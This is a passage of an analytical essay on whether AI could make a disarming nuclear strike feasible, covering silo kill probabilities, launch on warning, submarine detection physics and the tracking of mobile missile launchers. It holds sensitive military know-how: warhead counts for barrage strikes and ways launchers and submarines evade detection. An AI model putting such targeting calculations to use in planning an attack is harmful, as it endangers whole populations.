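In the same exchange, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT called the accuracy argument credible but of limited strategic importance, because only the United States and Russia kept a significant fraction of their weapons in silos. That objection was good in 2018 but is weaker now that China has 343 silos, more than twice as many as Russia. Lieber and Press also pointed out that many states keep aircraft, mobile missiles and command posts in hardened shelters, which accurate warheads also threaten.

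### What is left for AI to improve

AI can't add much by making ballistic missiles more accurate, because they are already almost as accurate as they need to be. If every American warhead that worked also hit its target, two warheads that were each 85 per cent reliable would destroy a silo 97.8 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent at a CEP of 120 metres. Also raising reliability to 95 per cent would increase the figure to 99.75 per cent and reduce the expected number of surviving Russian silos from about three to fewer than one.

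If AI helps an attacker deal with unreliable missiles, it will probably do so by finding faulty components, improving maintenance or quickly sending another warhead when one fails. The attacker would also have to know that the improvement was real. The American military estimates reliability from operational tests, and a better design or simulation doesn't replace many of those tests. If the attacker's missiles shared an undiscovered fault, its reliability estimate could be badly wrong for all of them.

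AI could plausibly do more for conventional weapons. Lieber and Press argued in 2016 that these were a poor substitute for nuclear weapons against hardened targets, because they had to score a direct hit. Snyder's calculations cast doubt on this. A Tomahawk cruise missile that burrows into the ground and explodes within about nine metres of the centre of a Russian or Chinese silo can shake the missile inside to pieces. With a CEP of 3 metres, it would succeed 99.8 per cent of the time. The smaller, air-launched JASSM would succeed 92 per cent of the time.

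Those results depend on the missile arriving and penetrating the ground. With less favourable assumptions and a CEP of 4 metres, Snyder's figures fall to 80 per cent for the Tomahawk and 59 per cent for the JASSM. It is unclear how accurate these missiles are without satellite navigation, which Russia or China would certainly try to jam. They can also steer by comparing the terrain below with stored data, and better machine vision might improve this. An attacker would want hundreds or thousands of these missiles, which would be easier to afford if Pimpale is right that AI will make military engineering cheap. A conventional strike on silos would avoid the fallout and most of the fires that make a nuclear strike so hard to accept.

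Cruise missiles are slow, however. A Tomahawk flies below the speed of sound and has a range of about 1,600 kilometres, so a flight at full range takes well over an hour. A defender that detects the attack has far more time to react than it would against a ballistic missile.

### Launching before the warheads arrive

Better accuracy, better fuzes and extra warheads don't help the attacker if the defender launches its missiles on warning, because the silos will be empty when the warheads arrive.

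To launch its missiles before they are destroyed, the defender must detect and confirm the attack, its leader must decide to launch, and the order must be sent and carried out, all before the attacker's warheads arrive. *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (von Hippel, 2017) gives flight times of about 30 minutes for a ballistic missile from Russia to the United States and about 10 minutes for one from the North Atlantic off Norway to Moscow. An attacker can shorten the flight further with a depressed trajectory, a path flatter than the usual high arc, though this generally makes the missile somewhat less accurate.

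The new fuze matters most here because it can shorten Russia's warning time. When only a fifth of American submarine warheads could destroy a silo, a large attack on silos had to rely heavily on missiles launched from the United States, which gave Russia about half an hour, whereas submarines can fire from much closer. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in 2017 that Russia would have 15 minutes of warning or less, against about 30 for the United States, because Russia then had no working satellites to detect launches and depended on radars that can't detect missiles below the horizon.

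The United States and Russia both keep the ability to launch on warning. American commanders deny that theirs is a "hair-trigger" posture. Von Hippel thinks it is one. The United States has less need of it than Russia, because most of its deployed warheads are on submarines and at bomber bases. It could wait out an attack on its silos and still retaliate. Russia has about half of its deployed warheads on land-based missiles, so it would lose more by waiting. (Britain and France have no silos to empty.)

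China's posture has changed fastest. At the end of 2017, von Hippel wrote that China had no early-warning system and so could not launch on warning. Korda (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon's latest assessment is that China is pursuing an "early warning counterstrike" capability. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground-based radars can then probably confirm the launch.

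That leaves about 26 minutes to confirm the attack, decide and launch if the flight takes 30 minutes, and about six if it takes 10. China's three new silo fields are deep inland, so a missile fired from the sea would take longer to reach them than to reach a coastal city, and the time left would probably be between those two figures.

The system may not be ready. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos with missiles, but Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists have not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm it. The Pentagon also reports that corruption left some silos with malfunctioning lids. More importantly, China stores most of its warheads away from its missiles in peacetime, so launch on warning would save very little of its arsenal from a surprise attack. It could save far more if a crisis had already led China to mount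 the warheads.

The empty silos also help China because an attacker that can't tell which silos hold armed missiles has to strike all of them. Aiming two warheads at each of China's 343 silos would take 686 warheads, almost two-fifths of those the United States has on missiles or at operational bases.

Still, no defender can be sure that it would launch in time. Warning systems on both sides have produced false alarms, and so far the people in charge have recognised them as false or decided not to act. A leader who remembers that history might wait, which is what the attacker needs, but the attacker can't be sure of it. If the attacker puts the chance of a launch on warning at one in five, then even with flawless missiles it faces a one in five chance that every armed missile in the silos will be on its way before its own warheads land. More accurate weapons wouldn't reduce that danger. Only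 a shorter warning, a disrupted decision or a good missile defence would.

AI could help an attacker shorten the defender's warning time, and cruise missiles are probably the most worrying case. They don't produce the long, hot plume that infrared satellites detect, and Snyder thinks defenders may be unable to detect American ones reliably. Cruise missiles are slow, but that wouldn't matter if they all arrived together and undetected. Software that planned routes around radars and timed hundreds of missiles to arrive in the same minute would make such an attack easier. But Snyder also points out that hundreds of missiles are much harder to hide than one. The first explosion would also warn the crews of every silo that was still intact. An attacker might instead try to blind or confuse the warning system itself, which is better classed as an attack on command.

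### Bombers on their airfields

Bombers parked in the open lack the protection that silos give missiles. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched more than a hundred small drones from trucks parked near several Russian airfields, including one in Siberia. The service said the drones could switch to AI guidance if they lost contact with their operators. The drones probably destroyed seven Tu-95s, about a tenth of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers.

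The raid gives some reason to think a disarming strike could work, because cheap conventional weapons did permanent damage to a nuclear force without any ballistic missiles for Russia's early-warning network to detect. But most of the bombers survived, even though the attack surprised Russia and the aircraft were parked in the open. In a nuclear crisis, Russia could scatter them or put them in the air. Bombers also account for only a small part of Russia's deployed warheads, and a drone that can wreck an aircraft's fuel tanks can't get through the armoured lid of a missile silo.

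## Finding missile submarines at sea

Premise 2 is that an attacker could find the defender's missile submarines. Most writers treat it as the decisive premise, since missing even one submarine could ruin the strike. No navy can reliably find them all today. Finabel (2026), a European military research centre, writes that missile submarines still operate with "near invulnerability".

The number of submarines an attacker would have to find at sea depends on how alarmed the defender is. In peacetime many are in port, where they are visible to satellites, and Pimpale argues that a surprise attacker would only have to search for a handful. After weeks of crisis, more would probably be at sea.

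Finding a submarine involves several tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. The attacker must detect a faint signal, locate its source, and establish that the source is a missile submarine rather than a freighter, a whale, a decoy or another kind of submarine. It must then track the boat until the attack. It must also sink every boat at nearly the same time, because the crew of any boat that survives may be able to launch.

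Tracking matters because a submarine's last known position goes out of date quickly. An hour after its last detection, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres per hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After a day, the circle covers about 180,000 square kilometres.

Tracking all the boats at once is also much harder than tracking any one. If the attacker is in contact with each boat 90 per cent of the time, and the gaps in contact are independent, it is in contact with all of a group of five 59 per cent of the time and all of a group of ten 35 per cent of the time. The attacker can choose when to strike, so even 35 per cent might be enough, but only if it can tell which contacts are real.

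### How the United States trailed Soviet submarines

The United States was often able to find Soviet missile submarines at sea during the Cold War. Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to cross the open ocean to patrol near the American coast. They were also loud. According to the Naval Submarine League, an American association, their propellers and machinery mounted directly on their hulls produced steady, predictable tones. SOSUS, an American network of microphones on the seabed, could follow those tones across an ocean.

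The US Navy used reports from SOSUS to send attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, to trail the Soviet boats, meaning to follow them in secret. The Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse* describes operations so sensitive that until the late 1970s even the Navy's top secret documents did not mention them. The museum also recounts how USS Batfish, towing a sonar array 1,100 feet long, intercepted a Soviet Yankee-class missile submarine in the Norwegian Sea in March 1978. Batfish lost contact in a storm but later trailed the boat for 44 days without a break.

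*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, as saying of Soviet submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) concludes from evidence of this kind that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts are willing to admit. *Article Review 41* (Ross, 2015) praises that research but predicts that critics will object to its frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have". The objection is partly fair, because nobody ever tested whether the Navy could have sunk all the submarines it was trailing before any of them fired.

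According to a book passage quoted in *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), the American strategy relied on Soviet submarines staying fairly noisy, their crews not knowing how often Americans followed them, and the submarines continuing to patrol in the open sea. None of these conditions lasted. The Soviet Navy learned of American proposals to trail its boats and built quieter submarines, with missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home. By 1985 the head of the US Navy expected the Soviet Union to keep its missile submarines under the Arctic ice as a secure reserve (U.S. Naval Institute, 1985).

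The United States then planned to go in after them. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) reports that US strategy in the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines. The Soviet Union had probably expected this. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (Center for Naval Analyses, 1986) concludes that American statements since 1970 would have led any reasonable analyst to infer that these boats were targets. The plan needed many attack submarines. The United States had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, but only 50 in service by 2022.

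The Cold War showed that a navy can find and follow another country's missile submarines without outside experts noticing. But the American advantage depended on Soviet submarines being loud, and AI would have to restore it against much quieter ones.

### How far away sonar can detect a submarine

Passive sonar is a set of underwater microphones, or hydrophones, with software that picks out a submarine's sound from the background. Because it emits nothing, it doesn't reveal that anyone is listening. The sonar equation gives its performance:

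signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

Each term is in decibels, and an increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much power. The sonar detects the submarine if the signal excess is zero or more.

- The source level is how loud the submarine is at a distance of one metre.
- Transmission loss is how much the sound fades on the way to the hydrophones.
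- The noise level covers everything else in the water, such as ships, waves and animals.
- Array gain is the benefit of combining many hydrophones, so that sound from one direction adds up while much of the noise cancels out.
- The detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out before the software reports a contact.

Premus and colleagues (2025) describe a buoy with 32 hydrophones spread over 37 metres. In ideal conditions, that many hydrophones give an array gain of about 15 decibels.

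Suppose a submarine's source level is 120 decibels, the figure one Chinese source claimed in the early 2000s for China's Type 094 missile submarines. (Decibels are measured against a different reference level underwater, so this is much quieter than 120 decibels in air.) If the noise level is 70, the array gain 15 and the detection threshold 5, the sonar will detect the submarine as long as the sound loses no more than 60 decibels on the way.

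How far the sound travels before it loses 60 decibels depends on how it spreads. In deep water it first spreads in every direction, like a growing sphere, and the loss is 20 × log₁₀(distance in metres), which reaches 60 decibels at one kilometre. Sound trapped between the surface and the seabed, or between layers of water, can only spread sideways, like a growing cylinder. The loss then grows half as fast, at 10 × log₁₀(distance).

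Suppose AI improves the processing by 10 decibels. The table shows the new detection range of a sensor that could previously detect a submarine 10 kilometres away, and the number of sensors that would be needed to watch 30 million square kilometres of ocean, roughly the scale of the American patrol areas.

| | Spherical spreading | Cylindrical spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Range before the improvement | 10 km | 10 km |
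| Sensors needed before | about 95,000 | about 95,000 |
| Range after a 10-decibel gain | 32 km | 100 km |
| Sensors needed after | about 9,500 | about 950 |
| Range if the submarine then becomes 10 decibels quieter | 10 km | 10 km |

The sensor counts come from dividing the ocean's area by the area each sensor covers, which is a circle. Circles can't cover the whole ocean without overlapping, so the real numbers would be about a fifth higher. The gain from better processing is still very large, but the last row shows that the defender can cancel all of it by making its boats 10 decibels quieter. In the equation, each decibel of quieting offsets a decibel of processing.

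Sound travels less predictably in real water than in either model of spreading. Stefanick reports measurements near Hainan, the island where China bases most of its missile submarines, in which small changes in direction altered the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can vary a hundredfold, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, off northern Russia, growing ship traffic has been raising noise by about 10 decibels per decade, which would cancel the whole improvement in the table. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that warming oceans will change how sound travels, and so how well submarines can hide.

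A Chinese naval study estimated how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. Against a slow submarine, an array towed by a ship had a range of 1 to 6 kilometres, and a large seabed array had a range of 5 to 63 kilometres. Against a fast one, the ranges rose to as much as 49 and 90 kilometres respectively, but missile submarines on patrol have little reason to go fast.

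### What machine learning can add

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) surveyed the technologies that analysts most often cite as threats to missile submarines and found that only one, AI applied to passive sonar, could improve detection. Sanchez expects the improvement to be incremental and considers it highly unlikely that a threat to these submarines will appear in the coming decades.

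AI can improve sonar by learning to tell a submarine from a fishing boat more reliably than older software, modeling how sound travels through a particular patch of water, and examining far more data than human operators could. Breaking Defense reports that the United States, Britain and Australia planned to use AI on patrol aircraft to process data from sonobuoys, floating sensors that the aircraft drop into the sea.

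But software can only use information that reaches the hydrophones. Stefanick finds that neural networks do best when engineers combine them with ocean physics and conventional methods, and that published systems still perform worse as the signal gets fainter relative to the noise. Once the software is using nearly all the information in the recording, further gains must come from a bigger array, a longer recording or a closer sensor. A tenfold increase in hydrophones gives at most 10 decibels, so the 37-metre array above would have to be about 370 metres long. Longer recordings help even less. For steady broadband noise, gaining 10 decibels takes about 100 times as much listening, so one minute becomes an hour and 40 minutes. In that time, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres per hour would travel about 17 kilometres.

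False alarms are another limit. Suppose 95,000 sensors each check for a submarine once a minute, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time. The network would report about 137 nonexistent submarines a day. A stricter detection threshold would reduce that number, but the sensors would also miss more real submarines. Better classification should help a great deal, and it may be where AI matters most. But Stefanick notes that software for joining contacts into tracks can fail completely if there are too many false alarms, even with unlimited computing power.

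Attackers can keep improving their detection software, while American submarines are already so quiet that making them 10 decibels quieter may be impractical. But the short range at which these submarines can be detected limits this advantage. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either crew detecting the other in time. If a sensor can detect such a boat from one kilometre away, watching 30 million square kilometres takes about 9.5 million sensors. If sound spreads spherically, a 10-decibel improvement in detection would still leave the attacker needing about 950,000.

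### Active sonar

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so quiet machinery does not protect a submarine from it, though coatings that absorb the pulse help somewhat. The sound has to travel to the submarine and back, so it loses twice as many decibels as it would travelling one way. A 10-decibel gain therefore multiplies the range by only 1.8 under spherical spreading and 3.2 under cylindrical spreading. Stefanick gives ranges of about 3.5 to 5 kilometres for one high-frequency active sonar in the Yellow Sea.

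The larger problem with active sonar is that a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so it can steer clear. AI can distinguish a submarine's echo from echoes off the seabed and combine readings from many silent receivers around one loud source, but it can't keep the source from being heard. That doesn't matter to a country guarding its own coast, but a country searching for American submarines would have to fill the open ocean with loud transmitters, which the United States would notice.

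### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A submarine's steel slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Sensors can detect the distortion at about a kilometre, but it fades with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive would have only ten times the range. Some researchers claim a range of 6 kilometres for new quantum magnetometers, which would take a roughly 200-fold improvement in sensitivity. Even at that range, watching 30 million square kilometres would take about 265,000 sensors.

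City St George's, a London university, published an argument in September 2025 that AI, drones, radar satellites and new magnetometers will leave submarines few places to hide. Sanchez disagrees about the magnetometers, concluding in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a longer summary of the same research, that quantum sensors don't address what currently limits detection. That seems right, because AI can help subtract the natural magnetic background but can't stop a submarine's magnetic signal from weakening with the cube of distance. More sensitive instruments are also easier to fool with a decoy that produces a similar distortion. Electric and gravitational fields are even less useful for detection. A submarine's electric field fades into natural noise within tens of metres, and gravity measurements from ships and aircraft are too coarse to pick out a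 submarine.

### Radar and lasers from orbit

Satellites could in principle watch whole oceans, which would remove the need for hundreds of thousands of sensors in the water. A submarine leaves a wake, and radar can sometimes detect the part of it that reaches the surface. The United States and the Soviet Union worked on this for years. But the wake at the surface becomes extremely weak when the submarine is slow and deep. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick cites, the chance of detection fell sharply in those conditions and in strong winds.

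AI could learn to recognise patterns that human analysts would miss, and it is hard to say how faint a wake it might eventually detect. But wind and waves can erase the wake altogether, and a more sensitive detector will also pick up more natural ripples. The defender can jam the radar or feed it false echoes.

Lasers can detect objects below the surface, but seawater absorbs and scatters their light. Suppose a laser beam loses half its strength every 25 metres, though in most of the sea it would fade faster. A pulse that travels 200 metres down and back passes through 400 metres of water and is halved 16 times, which leaves about one part in 65,000. The submarine would also reflect only a little of the light that reached it, weakening the signal further. Chinese researchers reportedly want to reach a depth of 500 metres from orbit, where the water alone would leave about one part in a trillion.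 AI can help extract a weak signal from noise, but only if some of the reflected light reaches the detector.

Clouds also block lasers, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the time. Stefanick uses a published model of the energy needed per pulse to calculate that a satellite laser would have to average about 2 kilowatts, a fifth of the minimum power for a laser weapon. Sanchez judges that lasers and other space-based sensors would need advances far beyond what appears plausible in the foreseeable future.

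### Drone swarms

If sensors can detect submarines only from nearby, an attacker could try to put a great many sensors in the water. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of unmanned vessels could one day make American missile submarines vulnerable. Autonomy is usually considered the hardest part of building these vessels, and AI should improve it a lot.

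Underwater drones' energy supply is harder to improve. Chinese researchers calculated that one large drone, with a better power source than it has now, could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres per hour, so it could follow a submarine for less than 13 days at that speed. Diesel engines would last longer but are noisy, and a drone with a quiet nuclear reactor would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

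Drones with short endurance would have to take turns, each calling another to take over. Stefanick assumes they could signal each other over 10 kilometres, which would take a loud transmitter, and would wait on a grid across 10 million square kilometres so that one was always within range. This would take about 100,000 drones, not counting those in transit or under repair. The number depends on how far they can signal in secret, not how far they can travel. Doubling that signalling distance would cut the number to 25,000, but the submarine could detect a louder signal more easily. A state with a large lead in AI might be able to afford 100,000 drones through cheap mass production, but this would not make their signals harder to detect.

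An attacker might instead try to attach a beacon to each submarine before it left port. The defender could probably detect any signal strong enough for the attacker to track. The defender can also inspect the hull, as underwater robots already do for ordinary ships.

### China's seabed network

In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a Chinese plan for five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space. They see it as a challenge to the ability of American and allied submarines to hide in the western Pacific. In 2017 Chinese state media announced that China would invest about $300 million over five years in an underwater surveillance network for the South and East China Seas.

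The network could endanger American attack submarines operating near China, but it is much less of a danger to American missile submarines, which can threaten China from thousands of kilometres outside the network. Extending it across the Pacific would mean laying and powering sensors far from Chinese bases. AI could combine the readings from all five layers, but the data would still have to travel through cables and radio links that an enemy could cut or jam. In 2021 someone cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network, and nobody has publicly established who.

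China has also announced an AI system for detecting submarines. The German broadcaster DW reports that Western military experts doubt it is an immediate threat.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

The best-known forecast that submarines will no longer be able to hide is *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from the Australian National University. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues concluded that the oceans were "likely" or "very likely" to become transparent by the 2050s, meaning that sensors would be able to detect large objects such as submarines. They expected countermeasures to lower the probability only from very likely to likely.

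They reached this result by combining expert judgements. At a workshop in May 2019 they identified the scientific and technical questions that mattered, such as progress in batteries, underwater communication and new sensors, and gave each even odds to start with. They then estimated how strongly progress on one would lead to progress on another. For example, they judged that a state able to build a dense network of sensors would have a 90 per cent chance of making the oceans transparent, and that effective countermeasures would have a 75 per cent chance of preventing this. They added ratings drawn from published papers and combined everything using software for intelligence analysts.

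The method makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but it does not calculate how far away any sensor could detect a submarine. Every link in the model has a strength of 75 or 90 per cent, and most links lead towards transparency, so an optimistic answer was hard to avoid. The definition is also weak for judging whether nuclear war is winnable, because a navy that can detect submarines may still be unable to track and sink all of them at once. In an earlier study in the same Australian series, the naval historian Norman Friedman concluded that missile submarines were "likely to become less vulnerable in the future".

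The best argument for the Australian forecast is its long horizon. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond, and Sanchez's conclusion covers "the coming decades". But both authors reason mainly from sensors that exist or that engineers can already describe. As Bradbury and colleagues point out, nobody can predict science in detail more than about a decade ahead. If AI speeds up research enough, discoveries they expected by the 2050s could come much earlier.

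Sanchez and Stefanick also relied on public evidence, as did the Cold War experts whose confidence Long and Green showed to be misplaced. A secret breakthrough in detection is possible, but the defender is looking for one too. In October 1968, the Pentagon set up a research programme to study threats to American missile submarines so that it could counter them in time, according to a memorandum reproduced by the Naval Submarine League.

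Sanchez and Stefanick have a much stronger case on the physics. The known ways of detecting a slow, deep, quiet submarine either work only at short range or depend on signals that the ocean mostly destroys, and better software reduces these limits only gradually.

### Why Russian and Chinese boats are easier to find

American missile submarines leave port into the open Atlantic or Pacific, where they have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. They generally patrol alone. Russian and Chinese bases are close to American allies, and submarines leaving them must pass through waters those allies watch to reach the open ocean. China's geography is worse than Russia's because its nearby seas are shallow. The Yellow Sea is nowhere deeper than 140 metres, and the Bohai Gulf averages 18 metres, only 5 metres more than the diameter of a large missile submarine. China's submarines also seem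 to be noisier than American ones, though they are getting quieter. Russia's newest may be nearly as quiet as America's.

China and Russia respond by keeping their missile submarines in protected home waters, or bastions. China probably uses the South China Sea and the Bohai Gulf, and Russia the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. Longer-range missiles make this possible. China's JL-3, with a range of up to about 10,000 kilometres, could reach much of the western United States from either Chinese bastion.

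A bastion is smaller than an ocean, but still takes a long time to search. Stefanick describes a case in which ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres. The Americans know which fifth of the area each boat is in, detect anything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. If the boats stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Because they move, some enter areas already searched, and it takes about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any particular boat. The chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180 days.

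AI would speed up the search. If better processing extended the detection range from 10 to 32 kilometres, the search would take about 57 days instead of 180. That is still too slow for a surprise attack, and the searchers would have to keep track of the first boats they found while looking for the rest. With the original 10-kilometre range, ten attack submarines searching 30 million square kilometres for American boats would need about five years for the same 95 per cent chance of finding each one.

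The searchers would also be in danger. In a bastion, the defender can use aircraft, mines, seabed sensors and active sonar against them. Suppose these defences would detect an American submarine twice as quickly, on average, as it would find its target. The American boat would then find its target first only one time in three. If five boats each had to do this, the chance that all five would succeed would be about 0.4 per cent.

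Decoys lengthen the search further. A Russian design bureau advertises an underwater drone with a range of 1,400 kilometres that can imitate a submarine. In shallow water, a loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine might be enough, because many of the details that would reveal the trick are lost. AI could make such decoys more convincing. A defender that has monitored the same waters for years also has better data for training its detection software than an intruder does.

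An attacker would therefore do better to trail each missile submarine from the time it leaves port in peacetime, as the United States did in the Cold War. The defender can respond by "delousing", or searching behind its own submarines for followers. A missile submarine can also lead a follower past the defender's hidden sensors, even if its crew doesn't know it is being followed. Trailing every missile submarine constantly would occupy many of America's 50 or so attack submarines, which in a war over Taiwan would also have to sink Chinese ships and protect American carriers.

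Premise 2 is still most plausible against China, which has only six missile submarines. A few would be at sea in peacetime, and they all have to leave from bases that the United States can watch. The United States might well trail all of them at some moment, but it could not count on doing so. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer who wants the Navy to follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol, told Congress in 2018 that the submarines were not loud enough for the Navy to be highly certain of finding them once a crisis had begun.

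## Finding mobile missile launchers on land

Premise 3 is that an attacker could find the defender's mobile launchers. In some ways these should be easier to find than submarines, because they mostly keep to roads and return to garrisons that satellites can photograph. But they operate inside the defender's territory, behind its air defences and among many other trucks.

A launcher's first protection is dispersal from its garrison, which gives the attacker many places to search instead of one. The crew then moves it short distances between hiding places such as tunnels, shelters and woods, preferably under cloud or between satellite passes. The crew can also cover the vehicle with netting that disguises its heat, and other units can put out decoys. Lieber and Press (2017) write that China appears to plan to send its launchers from their garrisons to remote protected sites in a crisis. They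 add that this plan would fail if the attacker had already identified the sites or caught the launchers on the way.

All of this depends on the launchers leaving their garrisons in time. Bracken (2020) points out in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so would greatly intensify a crisis, so a leader might wait too long. In Pimpale's scenario of a surprise attack in peacetime, the launchers are still parked, and a few warheads could destroy a whole garrison of them. Against China, which stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles, the attacker might gain even more by destroying the storage sites.

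### How far a launcher can drive before the warhead arrives

Once the launchers have dispersed, finding one is not enough, because it can drive away before the attacker's warhead lands. The distance it can cover is:

distance = speed × (time since the last sighting + time to order the strike + flight time)

A launcher that travels at 40 kilometres per hour and goes unseen for 30 minutes can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After only 5 minutes unseen, the area is about 35 square kilometres.

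The attacker can try to destroy the launcher with a barrage, which covers the whole area with explosions. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, calculates how many warheads this would take. Li assumes that a 100-kiloton warhead has a lethal radius of 2.875 kilometres against a typical mobile launcher. This is more than ten times the lethal radius of a larger warhead against a silo, because a truck is much easier to destroy. To leave no gaps, Li counts only the largest square that fits inside each circle of destruction. Its area is twice the radius squared, or about 16.5 square kilometres. The barrage therefore takes about 76 warheads if the launcher has had 30 minutes to move, and two or three if it has had 5 minutes.

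Launchers this heavy need decent roads, so the attacker might aim only at the roads. Li's figure for China was 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre of land. At that density, the larger circle contains about 214 kilometres of road. Each warhead covers up to 5.75 kilometres of it, so 37 warheads would be enough. Aiming only at roads stops saving warheads once there is more than about 0.35 kilometres of road per square kilometre, because explosions spaced along the roads would then cover the whole area anyway. China has built many roads since Li wrote, so this method probably no longer helps much in its crowded east.

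The table gives the number of warheads needed for one launcher moving at 40 kilometres per hour. The figures for the other two yields assume that the lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield.

| Time unseen | Area | 0.3 kilotons | 100 kilotons | 455 kilotons | 100 kilotons, roads only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 km² | about 100 | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 minutes | 270 km² | about 790 | 16 | 6 | 8 |
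| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | about 3,700 | 76 | 28 | 37 |

The 0.3-kiloton column shows that the small warheads a low-casualty strike depends on are almost useless against a launcher on the move.

The middle row is Li's own case. Li gives a missile fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away a flight time of 14 minutes, so the row describes an attacker that knows exactly where the launcher is at the moment of firing. Better satellites alone can't improve on that result. The attacker would also have to send the missile new directions in flight, have a weapon already overhead, or predict where the launcher was going. Sending new directions would expose the missile to hacking. A weapon that recognised the launcher on its own in the last seconds of flight would avoid that problem, and better machine vision would help engineers build one.

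Li assumed that China would have about 20 such launchers, and concluded that the United States could destroy them all if it knew where they were. Even at 80 warheads each, the figure for launchers moving at 90 kilometres per hour on a dense road network, the 1,632 100-kiloton warheads then on American submarines would have been just enough. China now has 132 launchers for intercontinental missiles alone. At 16 warheads each, a barrage would take about 2,100 warheads, more than the 1,770 that the United States has on missiles or at operational bases. Russia's 198 launchers would take more than 3,000 warheads. China also appears to be adding to its force. Asia Times reported that what looked like a new road-mobile intercontinental missile, the DF-61, appeared in a Beijing parade in September 2025, though it was unclear whether the canisters held missiles.

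The barrage calculation assumes that launchers never stop, which favours the defender. In practice they are parked much of the time, and they are vulnerable then if the attacker has seen where they went. In one Chinese exercise that Li describes, preparing a missile for launch took 27 minutes, a long time for a launcher to stay in one place.

### Watching the roads from orbit

To keep the circle small, the attacker must keep the time between looks at each launcher, called the revisit time, short. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a commercial constellation of 21 camera satellites that can photograph a given place about six times a day, or once every four hours on average. A launcher could drive 160 kilometres in that time. The operator plans to reach 30 looks a day, which would still leave an average gap of 48 minutes.

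Cameras also need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that places on land have both for about 30 per cent of hours on average. They checked hourly weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that satellites could have photographed all four at once in only 64 hours of 2021. Tracking launchers continuously therefore requires radar, which works at night and through cloud.

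Radar satellites can observe the ground in two ways. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes it collects along its path to act like one enormous antenna. It produces sharp images, but mainly of stationary objects. Moving-target detection relies on the Doppler effect, in which an object moving towards or away from the radar slightly changes the frequency of the echo. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own motion changes the frequency far more than a truck's does, but a Canadian satellite has detected cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometres per hour.

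Li tested whether a planned American network of 21 radar satellites could follow a Chinese launcher from one hiding place to the next. Each satellite would orbit at 1,000 kilometres and could watch a given point for up to 13 minutes before handing over to another. Li found several ways for the launcher to slip away:

- It can drive close to something tall. On a street with three-storey buildings beside it, a satellite would have less than a one in four chance of having a clear view. On a road lined with trees, it would have almost none.
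- It can drive at right angles to the radar beam, so that it is moving neither towards the satellite nor away from it. It then disappears from moving-target radar for between 36 and 100 seconds. If it turns at a busy junction in that time, the radar may not be able to tell which of the vehicles that reappear is the launcher.
- It can hide inside a box with flat, slightly tilted sides, which reflect the beam away from the satellite.

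The box has the largest effect in Li's calculations. Li assumes that an ordinary launcher reflects as much radar energy as an ideal target with an area of 10 square metres. If the box cut this to 2 square metres, the United States would need 50 satellites instead of 21 to keep the same coverage. At 0.2 square metres it would need 200, and at Li's theoretical limit of 0.01 it would need 2,139.

In 2007 a network of 200 radar satellites looked unaffordable. That year the Congressional Budget Office estimated that designing and building 21 capable satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion, and that operating them for 20 years would cost a similar amount. Those 21 could have taken detailed pictures of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran report that raising this to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, with each additional one costing about $1 billion.

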